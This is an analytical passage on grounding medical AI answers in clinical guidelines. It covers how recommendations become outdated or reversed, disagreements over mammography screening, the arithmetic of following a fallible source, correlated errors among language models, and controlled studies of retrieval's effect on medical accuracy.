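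The difference may arise partly because a guideline contains many recommendations and counts as outdated only when enough of them are. For example, a guideline might have 20 recommendations, each with an independent 6% chance of becoming outdated in any year, and count as outdated once five of them are. The chance that it is outdated would then be under 1% after one year, 24% after three and 65% after five. Recommendations can therefore become outdated at a steady rate while the guideline counts as current for years and then quickly becomes outdated. Review schedules may add to the effect, since NICE was assessing its guidelines three years after publication and could have found several years' problems at once.

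A grounded model usually answers from a passage, so for its purposes it is more useful to measure how long individual recommendations last than how long whole guidelines do. A guideline that its issuer still considers current can contain several passages that newer studies have made outdated. The Spanish figures also show that a recommendation's age should be counted from the evidence search, not the publication date. If a panel takes a year to write up its evidence, about 8% of its recommendations will be outdated when the guideline is published.

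These estimates are less precise than their decimal places suggest, and different judges could have produced a noticeably different curve. The Spanish team's clinical experts and methodologist often disagreed about which studies were important enough to count, with agreement of only 0.1 to 0.2, not far above chance.

A newer cohort comes from COVID-19, a field that moved unusually fast. During the pandemic, NICE kept "living" guidelines, which staff checked every week and revised one recommendation at a time. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, followed 1,182 recommendations and found a median life of 739 days. Recommendations about drugs lasted a median of 335 days, compared with 775 for other treatments.

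The COVID-19 figures don't directly measure error either. McFarlane and colleagues counted a recommendation as ended when NICE withdrew it, moved it to another guideline, or updated it in any way, even to add a hyperlink or make a sentence clearer. The same few lifespans, such as 739 and 775 days, recur across unrelated categories, which suggests that NICE replaced or withdrew many recommendations in batches. Some of the advice was about running services during a pandemic and may no longer have been needed.

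Most surprisingly, they found that recommendations based on committee consensus lasted longer than those based on quantitative studies (739 days to 321). Neuman and colleagues had found that recommendations based on opinion were less durable than those based on several trials. The mix of topics explains some of the contrast, because more than half of the COVID-19 recommendations were about organising services. But consensus also lasted longer among recommendations on treatments alone (354 days to 205). In a young field, researchers are probably still studying the questions that already have some studies behind them, so new results keep appearing. If nobody is investigating a question, there are no new results to change a committee's opinion on it. Level of evidence is therefore a reasonable guide to how long a recommendation will last in an established field like cardiology, but a poor guide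 for a new disease.

### Outdated, omitted and reversed

An outdated recommendation can still be right. Of the 113 Spanish recommendations, 25 needed updating, but new studies changed the direction of only one, on drug treatment for depression. In many of the others, they mainly changed the quality of the supporting evidence. A model that repeated such a recommendation might give acceptable advice but misstate how sure doctors are of it.

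Omission is harder to interpret. A panel may drop a recommendation because it was mistaken, the treatment has gone out of use, every doctor now knows the advice, or another guideline covers it. Neuman and colleagues asked guideline bodies to explain why they downgrade, reverse or omit recommendations. *Retiring a clinical guideline* (2025), from Ireland's health-quality authority, HIQA, distinguishes retiring a whole guideline from updating it or revalidating it, which means confirming that it still holds. A guideline is retired when neither updating nor revalidating it is appropriate or feasible, which can happen even if nothing in it is false.

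If an index holds both editions of a guideline, a question about a recommendation omitted from the new edition will retrieve the old passage, and nothing in the new edition will contradict it.

Reversals are the clearest evidence of error, and strict counts of them are low. In *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Gholami, Khan and colleagues (2021) compared editions from 20 societies on 129 guideline topics and found 11 reversals. They counted a reversal only if a society advised against something it had previously recommended, or recommended something it had previously advised against, and did not replace the old recommendation with another. Each topic covers many recommendations, so the rate per recommendation must be much lower than 11 in 129. However, the count excludes cases in which a panel found that one drug was useless and recommended another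 instead.

One of the 11 concerned pentoxifylline, a drug for severe hepatitis caused by alcohol. In 2010 the American College of Gastroenterology suggested considering it because it had lowered deaths in one randomised trial. By 2018 the College had withdrawn its support, citing nine further trials in which the drug had not improved short-term survival. The European liver association made the same change between 2012 and 2018.

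Other reversals rested on less evidence. In 2005 the American liver society suggested using a catheter in the artery to the lungs to guide fluid treatment in some patients with acute liver failure, and in 2011 it said the catheter was rarely needed. It cited no studies for either recommendation. The European Crohn's and Colitis Organisation turned against early use of thiopurines, drugs that suppress the immune system, largely because of one small trial with a wide margin of error. Newer editions are usually better informed, but readers can't assume so in cases like these.

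### What revision misses

All these figures measure changes that somebody made or judged necessary. A mistaken recommendation is counted only if researchers test it and a panel or reviewer recognises the result. The 80% of cardiology recommendations that survived a revision therefore include an unknown number of undetected mistakes, and some of the other 20% were changed for reasons unrelated to error.

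Guideline panels may keep a recommendation even after a later trial fails to support it. *Positive single-center randomized trials and subsequent multicenter randomized trials* examined treatments for critically ill patients that had appeared to save lives in a trial at one hospital. On the basis of such trials, panels had recommended or suggested seven treatments that researchers later tested again at several hospitals. Panels have since stopped supporting two, but the other five remained in guidelines as suggestions even after the larger trials found no clear effect on deaths. Some of the five may deserve their place for other reasons, such as a shorter stay in intensive care, but someone counting revisions would classify them all as durable advice.

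Panels also monitor some topics more closely than others. NICE gives priority to topics that change often, which makes sense with a limited staff but leaves slow-moving topics with less scrutiny. Cardiology guidelines seem to document their updating procedures poorly. Gomes and colleagues scored them on whether they described such a procedure, and the average was 1.6 out of 7.

A recommendation's age is limited evidence of its quality. One that has survived three editions may have passed repeated tests, or later panels may have copied it from the previous edition. A developer can tell which happened only by checking whether new studies appeared between editions and whether the panel considered them.

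### One screening question, several current answers

Guidelines that are current at the same time can also contradict one another. McAlister, van Diepen and colleagues (2007) noted in *How Evidence-Based Are the Recommendations in Evidence-Based Guidelines?* that different bodies often give conflicting advice on a condition while citing the same randomised trials.

*Exploring the concordance of recommendations across guidelines on chest imaging* compared 44 recommendations on chest scans in COVID-19 with reference recommendations on the same questions. Eight agreed in both direction and strength, 28 agreed in direction but differed in strength, and 8 differed in direction. Disagreement was probably worse than usual because the disease was new, but it is plausible that panels elsewhere also differ more often over how strongly to advise something than over whether to advise it.

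Breast cancer screening has far more evidence behind it, and major American bodies still disagree about when women at average risk should start having mammograms and how often. In its *Final Recommendation Statement*, the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel on prevention, recommends one every two years from age 40 to 74. The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, recommends the same interval but routine screening only from 50. Its guidance, *Screening for Breast Cancer in Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Adult Females* (2026), advises doctors to discuss the benefits and harms with women in their forties and to start screening those who want it. In *Mammography Saves Lives*, the American College of Radiology, whose members read the scans, recommends a mammogram every year from 40. Neergaard (2026) reported in *When should you get a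 mammogram?* that other groups start at 45.

The bodies rely on the same trials. NEJM Clinician's *New ACP breast cancer screening recommendations* reports that the ACP drew on the systematic reviews the Task Force had used, as well as work from Canadian and European guideline bodies. CancerNetwork (2024) published figures alongside the Task Force's decision that put the reduction in breast cancer deaths at 12% for women in their forties (interval from no reduction to 27%), 14% for women in their fifties (3% to 32%), and 33% for women in their sixties (17% to 46%).

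So screening appears to reduce breast cancer deaths by about the same proportion for women in their forties as for women in their fifties. But breast cancer is less common in the forties, so screening prevents fewer deaths. In computer models, starting mammograms every two years at 40 instead of 50 prevented an estimated 1.3 more deaths per 1,000 women over a lifetime of screening.

The dispute is partly about how far to trust these numbers. The Task Force gave weight to the modelling and to rising breast cancer rates in women under 50. ACP (2026) called the benefits for women in their forties uncertain, which is fair because the estimate's interval reaches zero. A large new trial in this age group could narrow the disagreement.

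It would not end it, because the bodies also have to weigh a prevented death against the harms of screening. These include false alarms, further tests and needless treatment. If *b* is the number of deaths prevented per 1,000 women, *h* the total harm to those women, and *v* the amount of harm worth accepting to prevent one death, then starting at 40 is worthwhile when

*b* × *v* > *h*.

Research can estimate *b* and count the events that make up *h*, but it cannot supply *v* or determine how bad a month of worry over a false alarm is. Two panels that accepted 1.3 deaths per 1,000 as exact could therefore still reach opposite conclusions. The ACP partly concedes this by leaving the choice to each woman.

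Values account for more of the disagreement over intervals. The ASCO Post's *ACP issues controversial new breast cancer screening guidelines* includes a criticism of the ACP's position on the grounds that yearly mammograms starting at 40 save the most lives. The USPSTF statement instead compares benefits with harms, for example deaths prevented per false alarm, and finds that screening every two years does better. Both claims can be true, since the extra mammograms may prevent a few more deaths but cause many more false alarms. There is also a factual dispute over how much the extra mammograms help. The Task Force cites US screening data showing no difference between yearly and two-yearly screening in how often doctors found advanced cancers.

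Money and capacity also influence policy. The Task Force's grade for its recommendation triggered wider insurance coverage in the United States. In Canada, Manitoba will lower its screening age to 40 on 31 December 2026. *Breast cancer screening age drops to 40* (Gerrard, 2026) quotes a breast cancer survivor who welcomed the change but doubted that the province had the machines and staff for it. A health service with too few machines could accept all of the Task Force's evidence and still start screening at a later age.

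The audit by Herrera-Perez and colleagues lists yearly mammograms for women in their forties as a reversal, but the radiologists recommend yearly mammograms from age 40. A grounded model could therefore cite a reputable source for either view. A rule of using the newest document would favour the ACP's statement of April 2026 over the Task Force's of 2024, although neither body has the authority to replace the other's advice.

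## The arithmetic of following a fallible source

Grounding can raise a system's accuracy even if the source is sometimes wrong, because a model answering from memory is sometimes wrong too. A simple formula shows how the two balance. Let *s* be the share of questions the source gets right, and *f* the share on which the system finds the source's answer and follows it. On the rest, the system answers from parametric knowledge, with accuracy *g*. If the system is as likely to follow the source when it is wrong as when it is right, then

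accuracy = *f* × *s* + (1 − *f*) × *g*.

With *s* at 90%, *f* at 80% and *g* at 80%, accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 88%. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the worked examples below. Nobody knows *s* for medicine as a whole, because the audits of medical reversals cover only practices that somebody chose to test.

### One thousand questions

Suppose a source is right on 900 of 1,000 questions, and a model answering from memory is right on 800. The model does much better on the questions the source gets right than on the 100 the source gets wrong.

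| | Model alone right | Model alone wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source right | 770 | 130 | 900 |
| Source wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

If the system always follows the source, its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. It corrects the 130 errors that only the model made, introduces the 30 that only the source made, and leaves the 70 that both made. The net gain is 130 − 30 = 100 questions, or 10 percentage points. This equals *s* minus the model's accuracy, *m*. If the system follows the source on a random share *f* of the questions, the gain is *f* × (*s* − *m*).

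The gain becomes a loss if *s* falls below 80%. Suppose the developer switched to an old index that was right on only 750 of the same 1,000 questions. Accuracy would drop to 75%, five points worse than the model with no sources, and every answer would still come with a citation.

On a harder subject, the model's accuracy would probably fall along with the source's. In the example, the model alone is right on 86% of the questions the source gets right and on 30% of those it gets wrong. If those rates held in a field where the source was right only 70% of the time, the model alone would be right about 69% of the time, and following the source would still help slightly. So a developer can't tell whether a weak source does harm without testing the model alone on the same questions.

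The net gain also gives every error equal weight. The 30 new errors would outweigh the 130 repairs if the average new error did more than 4.3 times as much harm as the average repaired one.

### When the model knows better

The formula assumes that a system follows right and wrong sources equally often. *FutureBench* (2026), which gives models true and false passages, suggests that whether this holds depends on what the model already knows. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer from 42.7% of the false passages on questions from before the end of its training data, and from 92.0% on later questions. Its accuracy with true passages changed much less, from 92.3% on the earlier questions to 86.9% on the later ones. DeepSeek-V3 adopted about 80% of the false answers even on the earlier questions.

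A system that departs from its source only when the source is wrong can be more accurate than the source. In the 1,000-question example, a system that always chose correctly between the source and the model would use the source's 900 correct answers and the model's answers to the 30 questions that only the model gets right, for an accuracy of 93%. It would still miss the other 70, which both get wrong.

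Choosing well between following a source and ignoring it requires some idea of how reliable the source is. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) prove that the score of any fixed rule, such as "always follow the source", is a straight line when plotted against *s*, the share of cases in which the source is right. On the 1,000 questions, the score for always following the source rises with *s*, while the score for always ignoring it stays at 80%. The lines cross where *s* is 80%, so always following the source is the better rule only when *s* is above that point.

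Researchers compared thirteen methods on general-knowledge questions, changing only the supplied facts. With one model, methods that followed the supplied facts or let the model choose whether to follow them gave 64 to 72 more right answers than wrong ones per 100 questions when the facts were right. When the facts were wrong, the same methods gave 57 to 74 more wrong answers than right ones. None of the thirteen methods did well in both conditions.

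A disagreement between the model and the source doesn't show which one is right. In the example, the source is right in 130 of the 160 cases where exactly one of them is right, so a system with no other information does best to follow the source every time. It would then get the other 30 cases wrong, though the model alone would have answered them correctly.

### Why models share their sources' mistakes

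If the model's errors were independent of the source's, the model would be right on about 80 of the 100 questions the source gets wrong. The example assumes it is right on 30, because a model's training text usually includes the same guidelines, along with articles, textbooks and patient leaflets that repeat them.

*Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) found signs of this in medical claims that lack scientific support. Models tended to repeat a claim more often when a larger share of the training documents discussing it supported it, and that share predicted their behaviour better than the number of supporting documents did. But when researchers asked four general models directly what evidence there was for such claims, 85% of the responses rejected them.

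That rejection rate may not apply to mistakes in official guidance. Many web articles explain that vaccines do not contain microchips, but few documents call an accepted practice useless before a trial overturns it. Even afterwards, the older documents remain. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) points out that outdated medical information is more common than new information, and that models can favour the most common information. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models on questions drawn from systematic reviews, and all eight relied on outdated knowledge.

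Shared mistakes don't change the net gain from grounding. If the model were right on 80 of the source's 100 errors and still right on 800 questions overall, always following the source would fix 180 errors and introduce 80, again a net gain of 100. But shared mistakes do make the source's errors harder to notice. If these were yes-or-no questions, comparing the grounded answers with the model's own would flag 80 of the source's 100 errors if the mistakes were unrelated, but only 30 in the original example.

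### When several systems follow one source

A cautious doctor might ask three systems the same question and go with the majority. Suppose each is wrong 10% of the time and the questions have yes-or-no answers. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. If all three follow the same source and the only errors are the source's, the majority is wrong 10% of the time.

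| Per 1,000 questions | Independent errors | One shared source |
|---|---|---|
| Average number each system gets right | 900 | 900 |
| At least one system wrong | 271 | 100 |
| Majority wrong | 28 | 100 |
| All three wrong | 1 | 100 |

Each system has the same accuracy in both columns, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the difference. When the systems share a source, fewer questions get a wrong answer from at least one system, but when one is wrong the others are wrong too, so a second opinion doesn't help. If errors are independent and one system is wrong, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the other two gives the right answer.

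Agreement between systems also becomes much weaker evidence. If three independent systems, each right 90% of the time, give the same answer, that answer is right 99.9% of the time. If they agree because they read the same guideline, it is right 90% of the time, so a doctor learns little from the second and third answers.

Adding more systems doesn't fix this. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) shows that a majority of independent voters, each right more often than not, becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) replaces the independent voters with jurors who all see one body of evidence. As that jury grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. For systems that follow one source, that limit is *s*.

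Voting can still correct errors that the systems make separately. Suppose the source is right 90% of the time and each system independently misreads it 10% of the time. One system would be right on about 81% of questions, ignoring misreadings that happen to correct the source's mistakes. A majority of three would read the source correctly 97.2% of the time and be right on about 87% of questions. With a thousand systems, accuracy would reach the source's 90% but would not exceed it.

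### How far models' errors overlap

Real systems fall between these extremes, even before developers ground them in the same documents. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

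Some of this overlap could come from the tests themselves. If an answer key is wrong, the most accurate models will tend to give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong. A plausible wrong option would also lead models to the same error without any common source.

A standard formula converts correlation into lost information. If *n* models have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, they are worth about

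*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.2 independent models. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The standard of correctness was the majority view of 100 people, and many items were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

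Newer models are more accurate but not more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, only 1.3 points above their average of 92%. The researchers caution that the effective number of independent judges, *n*_eff, does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. Adding weaker open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones doubled *n*_eff from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel was less accurate than GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 voting alone.

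Medical questions show a similar pattern. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers per question from one small model. On a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Because the answers came from one model, they should agree more often than answers from different systems.

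*Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* compared three models on 233 questions. GPT-5.1 made 5 errors, Claude Opus 4.5 made 8 and Gemini 3 Pro made 9. The reported p-values are possible only if GPT-5.1 shared four of its five errors with Claude and four with Gemini. Models that erred independently would usually share none. Five errors is a tiny sample, but this overlap is poor support for the paper's conclusion that the models' error patterns diverged.

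Combining models can still help. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, groups of five models generally matched or beat the best single model at diagnosing written cases. The benefit depends on how much the models' errors differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) makes the same argument mathematically and finds that some errors remain because all the models share the same weaknesses. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper recommends better models or grounding in place of voting. Grounding would correct mistakes about what the law says, but if all 15 models used the same faulty edition of the law, they would share its errors.

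### The monoculture debate

Economists and philosophers study a related problem called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Most of this work is about hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that employers can make worse hires on average if they all use one algorithm, even when it is more accurate than each employer's own judgment. This can happen because the employers' separate judgments together contain more information than a single shared ranking.

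In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think the danger is overstated, although Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper. Critics commonly complain that the same people will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one. That defence doesn't work for medical advice, because correct answers aren't scarce. When every system gives one patient the same bad advice, no other patient gets a good answer as a result.

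The paper's other arguments apply better. Assuming independent errors is unrealistic for people too, and doctors followed shared guidelines long before language models existed. The fair comparison is therefore with doctors who already share many mistakes. The paper also shows that one algorithm built by combining many can match or beat those algorithms working separately. In medicine, a single system that consulted several independent sources could do better than several systems that all consulted the same one. Also, once someone finds a mistake in a shared source, one correction can reach every system that uses it.

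Hedden and Raghavan also argue that market forces limit the damage, since an employer can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a mathematical bound on the loss in one such market. Developers of medical systems probably have less incentive to differ from their competitors, because a company takes on a legal risk if its system contradicts a national guideline but can cite the guideline in its defense if the system repeats the guideline's mistake.

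The objection they find most compelling is that monoculture can discourage exploration, so nobody discovers that an overlooked option is better. Medicine could have this problem. UK doctors disagreed about compression stockings after stroke, which made a trial easier to justify. If every doctor had consulted a system grounded in the guidelines, fewer might have doubted the stockings.

Grounding doesn't always make answers more alike, though. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) measured the variety of factual claims in model answers on 155 topics and found that RAG increased it. A model drawing on a varied collection may repeat the common view less than it would from memory. The risk of answers becoming alike is greater in medicine, where developers restrict the index to a few authoritative publishers.

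### Why a faithfulness score overstates correctness

Some developers might present a faithfulness score as the system's confidence in its answer. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give the correct relationship:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true, if faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true, if unfaithful).

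The accuracy formula also applies with faithfulness in place of following. Suppose 98% of a system's answers are faithful, 90% of those are true, and 80% of the unfaithful ones are true. The share of true answers is then 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.8, or 89.8%. A system that displayed "98% confidence" would overstate its accuracy by about eight percentage points. Making every answer faithful would raise the faithfulness score to 100% but accuracy only to 90%.

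The score also does not help anyone find the wrong answers. In the 1,000-question example with full deference, the 100 wrong answers score as well as the 900 right ones.

Fadeeva and colleagues estimate how likely a claim is to be true, using separate methods for claims that are faithful to the retrieved passages and claims that are not. In long answers, their estimate for a faithful claim is the probability the model assigns to its wording with the passages in the prompt. A low probability can flag a claim that the model took from the passages but misapplied to the question. This method is less likely to catch a mistake in a guideline, because a passage that states the mistake raises the probability of a claim that repeats it.

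*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 with misleading passages on questions they could already answer correctly. The passages led the models to abandon some correct answers and inflated their confidence. When only some passages were misleading, GPT-4o's confidence rose more than that of Llama 3.1, the weaker model.

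## What retrieval does to error rates in controlled comparisons

By the accuracy formula, grounding helps if the source is right more often than the model would be alone. Researchers have tested this many times by asking a model the same medical questions with and without retrieval. Some found large gains, some found no clear difference, and some found that retrieval made the answers worse.

### A pooled gain of about six points

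Liu, McCoy and Wright combined the results of tests of this kind into a weighted average in a 2025 meta-analysis for the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as an odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of RAG, with a 95% interval from 1.19 to 1.53.

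Suppose a model alone answers 70% of questions correctly. Its odds of being right are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.35 gives 3.15, which is an accuracy of 3.15 / 4.15, or 76%. The ends of the interval give 74% and 78%. A model that started at 90% would reach only 92%, because it has fewer errors to fix. Retrieval removes roughly a fifth of the errors in the first case and a quarter in the second.

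The interval describes uncertainty about the average effect, not the range of effects across individual hospitals' systems, which could be much wider.

The fairest baseline is the same model without retrieval, but not every study in the pool used it. One of the pooled studies tested Almanac, a RAG system for answering doctors' questions. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* describes Almanac as improving on products like ChatGPT and Bing. Those products had their own instructions and possibly different models, and Bing searches the web itself, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of retrieval. Studies also measure different things. A 2026 review by Wu notes that evaluation methods vary enough to limit comparison between studies, and a pooled odds ratio averages across these differences.

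Publication bias may inflate the average too. Many teams that test a medical RAG system also built it, and they have more reason to publish a success than a failure. They can also choose documents that suit the questions. In *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, retrieval raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 from 52% to 66% on 488 questions. The benchmark's makers warned that they knew what kinds of question it contained and could supply text tailored to them.

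Another meta-analysis, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, found a larger difference but is further from a controlled test. Systems with added help ranked the right disease first in 52.5% of cases, compared with 35.4% for models alone, about double the odds. But the help included extra training and software agents as well as retrieval, and the two groups contained different systems, often tested on different sets of cases. Models alone tended to score lower on sets with more ultra-rare diseases, so the choice of cases could explain some of the gap.

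### What 18 experts found at each stage

Kim and colleagues got a less encouraging result. They gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered every question with and without retrieval, which produced 800 answers. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgments in all.

Each question came with a list of must-have statements, the facts that a good answer needs. The experts counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported one of them. Only 22% of the 16 passages retrieved per question were relevant, or about three and a half. For 31% of the questions, none of the passages were relevant. Together, the 16 passages supported only 33% of the must-have statements. Search did worse on the exam questions than on the patients' questions, probably because a long case history contains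 many details that have little to do with the answer.

The models then chose poorly among the passages they received. Of the passages GPT-4o cited, 41% were relevant (its precision), and it cited 49% of the relevant passages (its recall). Llama's precision was 43% and its recall was 28%. On average, a GPT-4o answer cited 1.8 relevant passages and 2.6 irrelevant ones.

Retrieval also did not stop the models from inventing references. In Llama's grounded answers, 38% of the references matched none of the retrieved passages, and the researchers could not find 77% of those unmatched references anywhere. For GPT-4o, 10% of the references were unmatched, and most of those were real works.

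With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that contained no factual error fell from 68% to 62%. Llama's share fell by one percentage point, from 39.5%. The share of individual statements that were true fell by less than two points for both models. Coverage of the must-have statements fell by 5.4 points for Llama and hardly changed for GPT-4o.

These differences are small. Six points on 200 questions is 12 answers, which could be chance, and the experts agreed only moderately on factual correctness. Kim and colleagues argue that the comparison is still reliable because the same expert marked all four answers to a question, so a strict marker was strict with every system. This accounts for differences in strictness between experts, but not for experts who marked inconsistently. The study is stronger evidence that standard RAG failed to help than that it did harm.

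In the same study, retrieval helped when the search found support for a must-have statement and the model cited it. It raised coverage of such statements from 68% to 72% for GPT-4o and from 51% to 57% for Llama. When the search found no support, coverage fell by two points for GPT-4o and by more than six for Llama, as the models left out statements they had included when answering from memory.

Some of the new errors came from accurate text about something else. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama described the comic-book villain Poison Ivy, because the search had returned passages about her. GPT-4o called a patient's hormone level abnormal after reading a passage whose reference range did not fit the question. It also told someone that 400 mg was the safest single dose of Advil, apparently because several retrieved studies had used that dose. These errors came from retrieval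 rather than from the sources themselves, so choosing more authoritative documents would not necessarily prevent them.

### Filtering passages and rewriting the question

The same team tried two fixes. They trained a copy of Llama on the experts' relevance judgments to filter out irrelevant passages. They also had the model draft an answer and then search with the draft instead of the original question. A draft leaves out the distracting details of a long case and adds medical terms that a short question lacks. Searching with drafts raised the share of passages that the filter classified as relevant from 13% to 32%.

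The team tested the repairs on five sets of exam questions, retrieving between 1 and 32 passages. Llama's largest gains were on three of the question sets.

| Exam set and number of passages | No retrieval | Standard RAG | RAG with both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, 16 passages | 67.2% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| MedMCQA, 32 passages | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA, 32 passages | 13.6% | 18.0% | 21.8% |

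The paper's headline gain of 12 points is on MedMCQA, but standard RAG accounts for nine of them. The repairs made much more difference on MedQA, where standard RAG had slightly lowered the score. These figures are the best of six settings for each exam, which inflates them slightly.

GPT-4o gained less, 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA. It did not improve significantly on the other three sets, where it already scored between 86% and 93% without retrieval.

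Only 59% of the passages the filter kept were relevant, and it discarded about a third of the relevant ones. It still helped, which suggests that a lot of irrelevant text had been getting through. Like the search, the filter selected passages for relevance and did not check whether they were true.

### One guideline or fifty-five million passages

Vollmer and colleagues tested five models under much easier conditions, with 50 questions written to cover a single document, a German guideline on mouth cancer. Each model answered with and without the guideline. An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged hallucinations, defined as invented specifics or claims that contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge.

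| | Kim and colleagues | Vollmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Documents searched | About 55 million passages and abstracts | One guideline of 156 pages |
| Passages given to the model | 16 | 5 |
| Questions | From patients and exam-style cases | Written from the guideline |
| What the search found | 33% of the must-have statements | 92% of the guideline sections needed |
| Effect on accuracy | Slightly lower | 0.64 points higher on a scale of 1 to 5 |

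The two measures of search success differ, but the gap between 33% and 92% is too large for that difference to explain. More than half of the text that Kim and colleagues searched came from Wikipedia, and only about 1% came from clinical guidelines. A search of one cancer guideline can return the wrong section, but it can't return an article unrelated to medicine.

The effect of retrieval also depends on the type of question. Many of the German questions asked for a particular recommendation or the grade of evidence behind it, which a model can copy from the right passage. Exam cases usually require it to combine several findings into a diagnosis. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) offers this as one reason why textbook passages did not significantly improve a small model's accuracy on such cases. Switching to a version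 of the model trained on medical text raised accuracy by 6.8 points.

The remaining explanation is how much the model already knows. On the German questions, the three weaker models gained between 0.72 and 0.94 points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 0.36 and GPT-5 gained 0.30, and neither of these smaller gains was clearly different from zero. This fits the explanation, since a better model makes fewer errors for the source to correct. But a better model also has less room to improve on a scale that stops at 5. On 25 further questions from the same guideline, every model gained, and DeepSeek gained 1.24 points, as much as any of the weaker models. So a model that seems strong in general can still need help with the details of a specialist guideline.

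### Why similar tests disagree

In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) varied these conditions more systematically, testing five open-weight models on ten sets of medical questions with four search methods and four collections: PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, an archive of doctors' replies to patients, and Yahoo Answers, where anyone could post a reply. On most open-ended questions, retrieval changed the overlap between a model's wording and the reference answer by less than a point or two. On exam questions, it often lowered accuracy. Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3%, depending on the collection.

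The quality of the collection made surprisingly little difference. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 86.9% on the exams with PubMed abstracts, 86.5% with Yahoo Answers and 83.6% with medical textbooks, compared with 86.4% without retrieval. The model was probably answering mostly from memory, so its scores reflected little of what was in the passages and don't show that Yahoo Answers is as sound as PubMed.

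To separate searching from reading, the researchers picked 100 yes/no/maybe questions for which another model judged that every search method had found enough information. Retrieval raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 41% to between 54% and 66%, but Qwen2.5 72B, which is about the same size, did not improve. When the team mixed 20 unrelated documents into the retrieved results, every model did worse than it had with no retrieval. The unrelated documents made up about four fifths of those in the prompt, though the researchers call this a small amount of distracting text. Kim and colleagues found a similar share of irrelevant passages in ordinary searches.

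*MRAG* (2026) found that retrieval raised the average scores of all the models it tested, including Qwen2.5 72B. In the exam tests by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, that model's accuracy fell slightly with every collection. *MRAG* used a different search program, eight passages instead of five, and a prompt that had the model reason and then refine its answer. Any of these could explain the better result.

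The scores without retrieval differ even more. Kim and colleagues measured Llama 3.1 8B at 52.8% on MedMCQA, while Nourbakhsh and colleagues measured it at 80.8%. Both teams drew hundreds of questions from the same exam set, so chance differences between their samples can't explain a gap of 28 points. Differences in prompting or scoring probably do. Retrieval could raise the score by up to nine points in Kim's test, and lowered it by five to seven in Nourbakhsh's. This is consistent with retrieval helping weak baselines and distracting strong ones, but it also means that an apparent benefit may depend on how well the researchers prompted the baseline model.

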